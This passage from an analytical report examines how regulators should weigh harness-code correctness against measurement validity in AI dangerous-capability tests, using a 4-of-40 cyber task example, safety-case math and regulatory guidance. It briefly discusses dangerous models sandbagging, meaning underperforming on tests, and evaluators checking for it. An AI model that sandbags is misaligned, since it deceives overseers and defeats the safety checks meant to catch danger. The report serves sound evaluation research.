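This limit is 23.2% when v is 0.3, 15.2% when v is 0.6 and 5.8% when v is 0.9. If the regulator accepts a model only when the probability of danger is under 5%, v must be above 0.92, and no amount of work on the code can make up for a lower value.

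The reason for the limit is easier to see in a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They were concerned with scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Readers need the probability overall, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

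P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is flawed. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

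The same formula splits the 18.6% in two. If the code is correct and the test is valid, the probability of danger after a low score is 2.2%. If either fails, the score has taught the regulator nothing and she is back at 30%. The low score also makes a working test slightly less likely, because broken tests nearly always give low scores. The probability that both claims hold falls from 48% to 41%, so:

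0.022 × 0.41 + 0.30 × 0.59 ≈ 0.186

Almost 18 of the 18.6 points come from the chance that the test did not work. Checking the code removes part of that chance, but not the part due to an invalid test.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability of a catastrophe. They reply that when the estimate is extremely low, practically any other value would be higher. Their reply also works here, although the probabilities are much larger. A low score from a working test always lowers the regulator's estimate of the risk, so doubt about the test always raises that estimate back towards her prior.

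Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk of a collider producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Two other researchers found a real gap in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. After they corrected it, the estimated risk was still tiny. A flawed safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real, and the same applies to an invalid test of an AI model.

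### When checking the code matters most

The calculation depends only on the product of c and v, so a low c also limits how much a better test can help. Suppose a developer uses a test whose scores closely match success in realistic attacks (v = 0.95), but has just rewritten the harness in a hurry (c = 0.5). After a low score, the probability of danger is 18.7%. Raising c to 1 would cut it to 4.0%, while raising v to 1 and leaving the code unchanged would cut it only to 18.0%.

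The code checks would also reduce the share of dangerous AI models that score low, and so go undetected, from about 50% to about 9%.

An extra percentage point of c adds v points to q, and an extra point of v adds c points. If both kinds of work cost the same, the developer should start with whichever claim is weaker. However, the costs often differ widely. The BenchGuard audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15, while the laboratory trial with novices occupied 153 people for up to eight weeks. A developer with a weak test and slightly doubtful code could reasonably check the code first because it is cheap, provided it then works on the test.

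### Changing the assumptions

The first assumption to question is independence. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations, and treat the correctness of the calculations as independent of the other two. Logically, a calculation can be correct whether or not it is the appropriate one. But a regulator judging a developer's work from limited evidence may not be able to assume independence, because a team that is careful with its code may also be careful about what its test measures.

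Suppose the test is valid in 70% of cases where the code was correct from the start and in 20% of cases where it was not. With c at 0.8, the overall value of v is still 0.6. The probability of danger after a low score is 16.4%. It falls to 12.3% if a reviewer finds no fault in the code. The drop is slightly bigger than when the two claims were independent, because clean code is now also evidence of a valid test.

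Suppose the reviewer finds a fault, the developer repairs it, and the repeated test gives another low score. The probability of danger is then 25.6%. The code is now as good as in the other case, but the fault showed that the developer was careless. A regulator would therefore want to see what the checks found as well as the final result. Clean code would also become a weaker sign of care if every developer had to produce it to get approval.

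Work on the two claims could also compete for money and staff. Barrett and colleagues point out that claims in a safety case are often dependent because they share a budget and a team. They don't analyze this example, but a developer that spends its whole evaluation budget on code checks will have no money left to check whether the test is valid.

Another assumption is that an invalid test treats dangerous and safe AI models alike. Dangerous ones may be exactly those that underperform, either because they sandbag or because their most worrying skills need more time and tools than the test allows. The table starts from perfect code and a v of 0.6, then changes one assumption at a time:

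| Assumption | Probability of danger after a low score |
|---|---|
| An invalid test gives 90% of all AI models a low score. | 15.2% |
| An invalid test gives every dangerous AI model a low score, and 90% of safe ones. | 16.5% |
| The test is valid with probability 0.6 for a safe AI model, but only 0.3 for a dangerous one. | 22.9% |
| An invalid test still catches some dangerous AI models, and gives 70% of them a low score. | 12.5% |

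The second row makes little difference, because an invalid test was already passing nearly all dangerous AI models. The third is more serious because if a model's danger makes the test less likely to work, a low score is much weaker evidence, and verified code does not correct this.

The calculation treats validity as a yes or no, but validity is a matter of degree, as the last row shows. Ord and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by asking whether a theory or model is "adequate" for its purpose instead of whether it is correct. The correctness of code is also a matter of degree. For example, a misspelt label in the log is a fault that doesn't affect the score.

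### What verified code adds to later studies

Checking the code also makes validity studies easier to interpret, a benefit the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose the developer runs a criterion study, comparing scores on the 40 tasks with success in attacks on realistic practice networks. Suppose also that the study has a 90% chance of finding a strong relationship if the code is correct and the test is valid, and a 10% chance otherwise.

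If the study finds no relationship and the code is certainly correct, the probability that the test is valid falls from 60% to 14%, and the developer knows that it should probably replace the tasks. If c is 0.8, the probability falls only to 30%, because there is a 35% chance that faulty code spoiled the comparison. The developer might then abandon a good test, or keep a bad one in the hope that faulty code caused the result.

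If the study found a strong relationship, the probability that the test is valid would rise to 93% with verified code and 92% without it. The checks would make little difference because the study's success is also evidence that the code works. A badly broken harness would rarely produce scores that match real performance, so the result raises c from 0.8 to 0.96. After a low score for the new AI model, the probability of danger would be 4.7% with verified code and 6.0% without it.

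A criterion study can partly substitute for verification, but only for the version of the harness used in the study. A developer that later changes the code needs to check the new version before relying on the study's result.

### Arguments with more than two parts

A real safety submission has many more claims than these two. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a cyber inability case, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This part had seven components, of which three were claims that rested directly on evidence, such as "incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within 1 day", and four were supporting assumptions that linked the evidence and claims.

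They combined the components in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, on the assumption that they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a more cautious answer. If every component has the same probability p, an overall confidence of 95% requires:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27% (product)

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29% (sum of doubts)

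The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, and the calculation covered only one fragment of the full case. With lower illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, overall confidence was about 20% by the first method and zero by the second.

Now suppose that the argument for the 4-of-40 test also had seven equally doubtful components, and one of them was that the code is correct. If perfect verification made that component certain, the other six would need:

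p⁶ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.15% (product)

6p − 5 = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.17% (sum of doubts)

Certainty about the code lowers the confidence required in each of the other six components by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The developer can have at most 5 percentage points of doubt in total, which it now divides among six components instead of seven. If confidence in any one of the six were only 90%, overall confidence could not exceed 90%.

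These methods have a known bias against careful work, because adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the result. A developer that states all its assumptions will therefore appear less confident than one that leaves some out. Barrett and colleagues also note that the outcome might be better if several different arguments supported the same claim.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, as Ord and colleagues describe it, used three arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the earlier ones are wrong. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them show up in other ways. The third was that even if both of these arguments failed, observations of dense stars implied that black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly could not exist.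 If a developer had two independent arguments for safety, each with an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 96%.

The difficulty is again independence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied two arguments that a software-based safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One was that the system had passed 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other was that engineers had verified it against its specification. The verified program in this example is the safety system itself, while in an AI evaluation it is the harness.

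The testing argument would prove little if the oracle that judged the tests was wrong, as would the verification argument if the specification was wrong. Littlewood and Wright linked these possibilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they depend on each other. In one example, each argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%.

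That example is favourable because its inputs make the oracle more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when it is right (38%), so the two arguments rarely fail together. If the dependence were equally strong in the opposite direction, the formula would give a doubt of about 9%. That direction seems closer to normal practice, because engineers often derive the oracle from the specification. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, where the two tended to be wrong together, verification alone left a doubt of 12%, testing alone 7.4% and both 6.2%.

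A second argument can even reduce confidence. In an extreme case, 10,006 clean tests raised confidence in the claim from 80.0% to 99.96%, and successful verification alone raised it to 96.6%. With both, confidence was 96.7%, lower than with testing alone. Under the example's inputs, perfect programs were very rare, imperfect ones almost never passed verification against a correct specification, and every program passed against a wrong one. Successful verification therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to almost 4%.

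Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these inputs look unrealistic, and leave open whether real experts would hold such beliefs. A milder version is easy to imagine for an AI evaluation, since a short specification is easy to meet. If the verification record is perfect, the regulator should therefore examine the specification.

### The case against numbers

Someone who builds safety cases might object to the whole calculation because nobody can observe the value of v. A developer who prefers 0.9 to 0.6 can enter it, and with c still at 0.8 the formula will return 11.7% instead of 18.6%, even if the test has not improved.

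*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) is the most thorough criticism. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 techniques for calculating confidence, including five based on Bayesian networks. The inventors had usually shown that their technique gave a plausible answer in one worked example, and only two of the 12 techniques came with any empirical assessment. They then looked for cases in which each technique would give an implausible answer, and found them for nine. They argue that a plausible answer in one example doesn't show that a technique is reliable, and that a single implausible answer is enough to cast doubt on it. They conclude that the techniques need more evidence before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system can go into service.

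The calculation here has no better record, since nobody has compared its output with the fate of real safety submissions.

Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industry. Their most common methods were peer review, a deliberate search for objections, and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and worried about quantitative ones. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, list subjectivity, problems of interpretation and lack of trust among the reasons few people use numerical methods. They propose letting experts use vague but meaningful words to describe their confidence, and a program then combines these descriptions.

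Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method that Barrett and colleagues used, hold that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Barrett and colleagues report that the two recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems, which would exclude many dangerous-capability tests.

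A regulator who has to approve or reject an AI model cannot avoid judging how likely it is to be dangerous, even if she never writes down a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues also argue for treating confidence formally because safety claims are rarely certain, though they expect expert judgement to remain necessary.

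The objection rules out some uses of the calculation. A developer should not report "a 4.0% probability of danger" in a safety submission as if it had measured this. It would be more defensible to use the formula to compare options and see which conclusions hold when the inputs change. The conclusion that an invalid test limits the value of correct code holds for any v below 1, but the conclusion that validity work is worth more than code checks reverses when v is 0.95 and c is 0.5.

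Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the safety case.

### Whether "validated" causes over-trust

A regulator could also misread the evidence. Suppose a developer calls its evaluation "validated" but means only that the harness meets its specification. If the regulator takes the word to cover measurement validity as well, she will act as if c and v were both 1 and put the probability of danger at 2.2%. If v is really 0.6, the probability should be 15.2%, about seven times as high. Her estimate would be 13 percentage points too low, whereas the code checks themselves justified lowering it by only 3.4.

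The claim that regulators make this mistake is a conjecture. The closest support comes from warnings about related problems. Graydon and Holloway repeat other researchers' concern that an appearance of computational rigour could lead decision-makers to trust "superficially plausible nonsense". Littlewood and Wright say that the seductiveness of Bayesian networks can create unwarranted confidence in their results. Both warnings concern calculated numbers rather than the word "validated", and neither is based on an experiment with decision-makers.

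Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a broader version of the problem. They argue that a safety case once showed that its writers understood the system, but that this may no longer be true now that developers are under pressure to work faster and AI tools can produce coherent documents. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of their understanding and show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

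Researchers could fairly easily test whether the word "validated" makes reviewers trust an evaluation too much. They could give two groups of experienced reviewers the same safety submission, containing a weakness in the choice of tasks. One version would call the evaluation "validated", and the other would say that "the harness passed tests against its specification". If the first group rated the AI model as safer or missed the weakness more often, that would be evidence of over-trust. If the groups did not differ, regulators could worry less about the label.

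## What evidence a submission can offer for each claim

A developer can avoid the ambiguity of "validated" by submitting separate evidence for the software claim and the measurement claim. Most of the evidence about the code takes little work to produce, and an outsider can check it from the developer's files. Evidence about the measure takes more work, and some of it depends on people or models that few developers can access.

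### Evidence about the code

For the 4-of-40 test, the developer could submit five items. The costs are rough judgements for a harness of this size.

| Item | What it should contain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The tasks, settings, limits and scoring rule, and which document takes priority if two conflict | A few days of writing |
| Requirement-to-test table | At least one test and its expected result for every requirement | Engineers' time |
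| Control results | How the harness scored stored solutions, wrong answers and an agent that did nothing | A little computing, more if the developer has to add a way to replay attempts |
| Logs | Every message, submission and scoring decision, with the code and model versions | Storage, and removing dangerous details before sharing |
| Deviations | Every departure from the test plan, with the reason and the effect on the score | Very little time, but possible embarrassment |

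A deviation from the plan might be an engineer rerunning three attempts after a container crashed, or the provider updating the model halfway through the test. The developer can report deviations only if it had a plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice. In preregistration, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model.

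Without a plan, a developer could run the test several times and choose the result it liked. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task scores below the danger threshold of 20 in about 44% of runs. Five runs would give the developer a 94% chance of at least one score below the threshold. The International Network also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would help an auditor count the runs if the developer kept all the logs.

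### Evidence about the measure

The measurement claim needs different items, and a developer is less likely to have them:

| Item | What the developer could submit | Main cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined construct | A definition that also lists what it leaves out | A few days of experts' time | Common, though experts often disagree about the definition |
| Coverage argument | A table of attack stages and the tasks that test each one | Specialists' time, and new tasks to fill gaps | Often partial |
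| Elicitation record | Every setting tried, with scores at several budgets | Computing | Varies widely between developers |
| Comparison with other measures | Scores of many models on related and unrelated tests | Computing, and access to the models | Uncommon |
| Criterion study | Task scores compared with success in realistic attacks | Practice networks and professionals | Rare |
| Positive controls | Scores of experts, or of models known to have the capability | Experts' time, or access to unrestricted models | Rare |

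For the first item, the developer could define the construct as "the ability to find and exploit weaknesses on a single undefended Linux machine without human help". This is narrower than "cyberattack capability", but the 40 tasks could plausibly measure it. The International Network advises evaluators to state which aspects they excluded and to measure distinct skills separately.

DualChem, a recent chemistry test, shows what good coverage can involve. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale kept the data private so that models could not learn the answers. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Scale wants to know how much a novice could gain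 from using a model, but accuracy alone doesn't measure that, as the laboratory trial in biology showed.

Elicitation can use up many tasks. If the developer adjusts its prompts until the model does well on the 40 tasks, the final score may partly reflect tricks that work only on those tasks. The International Network's guide suggests starting with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the final test. To keep 40 test tasks at a 25% share, the developer would need 160 in total. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of tasks is usually what matters. Tuning on the test tasks is less of a problem for an inability argument than for a leaderboard, because it would normally make the model look more dangerous than it is.

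A large developer could afford a criterion study in cybersecurity, although it might struggle to find enough qualified people. If ten professionals each spent an hour on each of the 40 tasks and then 20 hours on a simulated company network, the 600 hours of work would cost $60,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, plus the cost of the network and of running the models. In biology, nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so any study has to use a harmless substitute.

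### Positive controls

A positive control is a test case that the tester already knows has the property being measured, so it should produce a positive result. It is the counterpart of the drug laboratory's reference standard. For the 40 tasks, the developer could use professional hackers or a model that has already broken into a realistic network. Claude Mythos Preview would be a candidate because it sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

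A stored solution tests only whether the scorer recognises a correct answer. A positive control has to find the answer, so it also tests the tasks, tools and limits. Suppose Mythos Preview, which can take over a simulated network, scored 7 under the limit of 30 messages. The test would have failed to detect a capable model, so the new model's score of 4 would not be reassuring. If Mythos Preview scored 31, the developer would know that the test can detect at least one capable model.

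Human experts have the advantage that their exams and work provide independent evidence of their skill. Their scores show that the tasks are solvable, but not that the agent loop suits an AI model. Their scores can also help with interpretation, such as deciding whether 10% is a strong or a poor result, an example the International Network gives. The model's 4 out of 40 is 10%, and it would look much better if professionals scored 6 than if they scored 35.

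Running a control model also tests the agent loop, but the model's developer may block cyberattack requests in the public version. An outside evaluator would then need a version without those safeguards, because refusals could otherwise make the control model look incapable. Some of the tasks may also have been in the control model's training data.

One positive control can expose a bad test, but it takes many to show that a test rarely misses dangerous models. The developer would need 59 control models without a miss to bring the 95% upper bound on the miss rate below 5%, by the same calculation as for clean runs of a propensity test. There are probably far fewer than 59 independently trained models with a proven ability to attack networks.

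### What current rules and guidance ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both claims. Signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility depends mainly on the specification, code and logs. External validity, meaning whether results hold outside the test, is part of the measurement claim. Internal validity usually means that the test supports the conclusion under the conditions tested. A faulty scorer or an unnoticed refusal could undermine it.

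The official text, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), says that signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one has "conclusively ruled out" systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists human uplift studies and research on "model organisms" (models that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous property) among the suitable methods. These are close to a criterion study and a positive control, respectively, but the code treats them as optional. It also requires a safety margin for flaws in the assessment, including inadequate elicitation. The developer of the 4-of-40 test might, for instance, lower its danger threshold from 20 to 15.

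The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendix 3's requirements for external evaluation. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. With this access, an evaluator could check elicitation and look for sandbagging as well as rerun the code.

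American guidance is voluntary and less settled. NIST published AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST appears not to have issued a final version, and the International Network's July guide still linked to the draft. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University researchers argued in their comments that accuracy is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a main objective.

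Keller and colleagues, writing for the same NIST centre, list open research questions that cover much of the measurement claim, including how well pre-release tests predict later risks, which human baselines are appropriate, and how to distinguish best or worst performance from average performance. A regulator could still ask for a criterion study, but developers would have no agreed standard for conducting one. This may improve for uplift studies, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide for comment until 22 February.

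The International Network's guide gives detailed advice on code, logs and elicitation, and tells evaluators to define a construct and justify their choice of tasks. But it doesn't cover propensity tests, human uplift studies or how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. A developer could follow all its advice and still not know whether a score of 4 out of 40 means the model is safe.

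ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, separates the two kinds of evidence most clearly. Clause 7.2, on test methods, requires a laboratory that develops its own method to show that the method suits its intended use, for example by testing reference materials or comparing results with another method's. Clause 7.11, on data and information systems, requires the laboratory to check that its software works properly before using it. An AI evaluator could adopt this structure now, but the standard doesn't supply a reference material for cyberattack capability.

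An audit requirement does not necessarily specify what evidence a developer must produce. The White House's SI Force set a deadline for hiring external safety auditors, but an auditor could confirm the score of 4 without questioning the limit of 30 messages. The regulator should therefore check that the terms of any audit, including one required by law, cover both claims.

### What to do while evidence about the measure is scarce

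A strict regulator could refuse to accept a safety claim until the developer shows that the test measures the danger. Correct code cannot make up for an invalid test, so accepting a claim without this evidence means accepting a risk of unknown size. Developers also have little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass them unless approval depends on it. The main drawback is delay, since newer models had replaced those tested in the laboratory trial with novices by the time its results appeared. A regulator who required a new trial for every model might block many harmless ones, or push developers towards small studies designed to succeed.

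Others would begin with code and records, because regulators can check these now and, as Chen's replay showed, the errors they would find can be large. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) also supports starting with records, because important information may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the beginning. The danger is that regulators never get to the harder part, and developers become very good at producing requirement tables while tests with limits that are far too low continue to pass.

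A precautionary regulator would treat a model as dangerous whenever the developer can't rule out danger. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it classified a model's cyber capability as "High" as a precaution. In August it could not rule out that another model was "Critical", and paused internal work on that model wherever the work did not meet stricter controls. Under this approach, a developer gains nothing from weak evidence and has a reason to pay for a criterion study if it wants the controls lifted.

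However, precaution puts controls on harmless models too. If 30% of new models are dangerous, as in the earlier calculation, a regulator who restricted every new model would restrict 700 safe ones in every 1,000. Security teams could lose tools they need for defence. The regulator also has to say how much doubt is acceptable, because no test can rule out danger completely. The developer has to show that the controls work, which requires another test with its own code and measurement claim.

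A regulator could combine these approaches by requiring code evidence and records with every submission, keeping precautionary controls in place by default, and relaxing them only after seeing evidence that the measure is valid. The developer of the 4-of-40 test would then submit its specification and logs, but keep its cyber safeguards at least until it had tried a higher message limit and a positive control. This seems better than treating the score as proof of safety or as worthless, provided the controls work and the developer can afford them.

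### An evaluation contract for the 4-of-40 test

A regulator needs to know exactly what the developer is claiming, whichever approach she takes. In September 2026 Lin and colleagues proposed an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect data to a claim. The evaluator starts with the claim or decision and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data are available.

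For self-driving cars, for example, California required companies to report their test mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. A company with few disengagements might have better cars, or it might have tested them on easier roads. National crash reports don't adjust for the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road may report more crashes even if its cars are safer. A study of Waymo's cars avoided this problem by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against human benchmarks. The comparison still depends on whether the people drove in similar places and conditions.

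The contract has five requirements, which the developer could apply to the 4-of-40 test as follows:

| Requirement | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Construct: define the capability and show that the outcome represents it. | Solving capture-the-flag tasks on one machine without human help |
| Exposure: state how many opportunities there were for the outcome. | 40 tasks, one attempt each, with up to 30 messages and three submissions |
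| Domain: state the conditions to which the claim applies. | This model version, the listed tools, isolated machines and no defenders |
| Capture: explain how the data arise and how the evaluator classifies them. | The scorer looks for the flag, and the log also identifies crashes and refusals |
| Governance: state who has the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluation is. | The developer chose the tasks and the threshold, and an outside reviewer has the full logs |

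Lin and colleagues point out that the developer often has the best access to the data but also an interest in the result. They would let the developer take part in the evaluation, but recommend transparency, outside audits and, where possible, independent replication.

The contract is only a concept so far. Lin and colleagues designed it for comparisons based on data from deployed systems, and say that its use in other fields needs more research. The contract has no separate requirement for elicitation or for correct code, so a developer could complete all five rows while using a faulty scorer. For a safety submission, the developer should add one row for elicitation and another for code correctness.

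Suppose that the developer has now verified the harness, but its only evidence about the measure is the apprentices' score. It originally concluded that the model could not materially help an attacker. A conclusion that its evidence supports would be:

> This version of the model solved 4 of 40 specified capture-the-flag tasks, with one attempt per task and a limit of 30 messages. The harness passed its tests against the specification, no attempt crashed, and a recount of the log gave the same total. Apprentices with a search engine solved 20 of the tasks. The developer has not tested whether more messages, better tools or repeated attempts would raise the model's score, whether the model was trying to succeed, or whether scores on these tasks predict success in real attacks. The result does not show that the model cannot help an attacker.

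Even the claim that "the model can solve about 10% of such tasks" would be too strong. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the developer had drawn its 40 tasks at random from a large collection, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the collection that the model would solve on one attempt would be about 3% to 24%. If the developer chose the tasks for convenience, it can't calculate such a range.

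The developer could strengthen its conclusion as it gathered more evidence:

| New result | What the developer could add |
|---|---|
| The score stays at 4 or 5 when the limit rises from 30 to 300 messages. | A tenfold increase in the message limit made little difference. |
| A model that has broken into a practice network scores 31 under the original limits. | The test detected the one capable model that the developer tried. |
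| The score stays at 5 after training on correct solutions to similar tasks. | This training revealed no hidden ability. |
| Twelve people and models with scores below 10 all fail to break into the practice network. | None of the 12 low scorers got in. |

The last result would be the most useful because it connects low scores with failure in a realistic attack. But with only 12 cases, the true rate at which low scorers get in could still be as high as about 22%, even if those cases were a random sample of low scorers.
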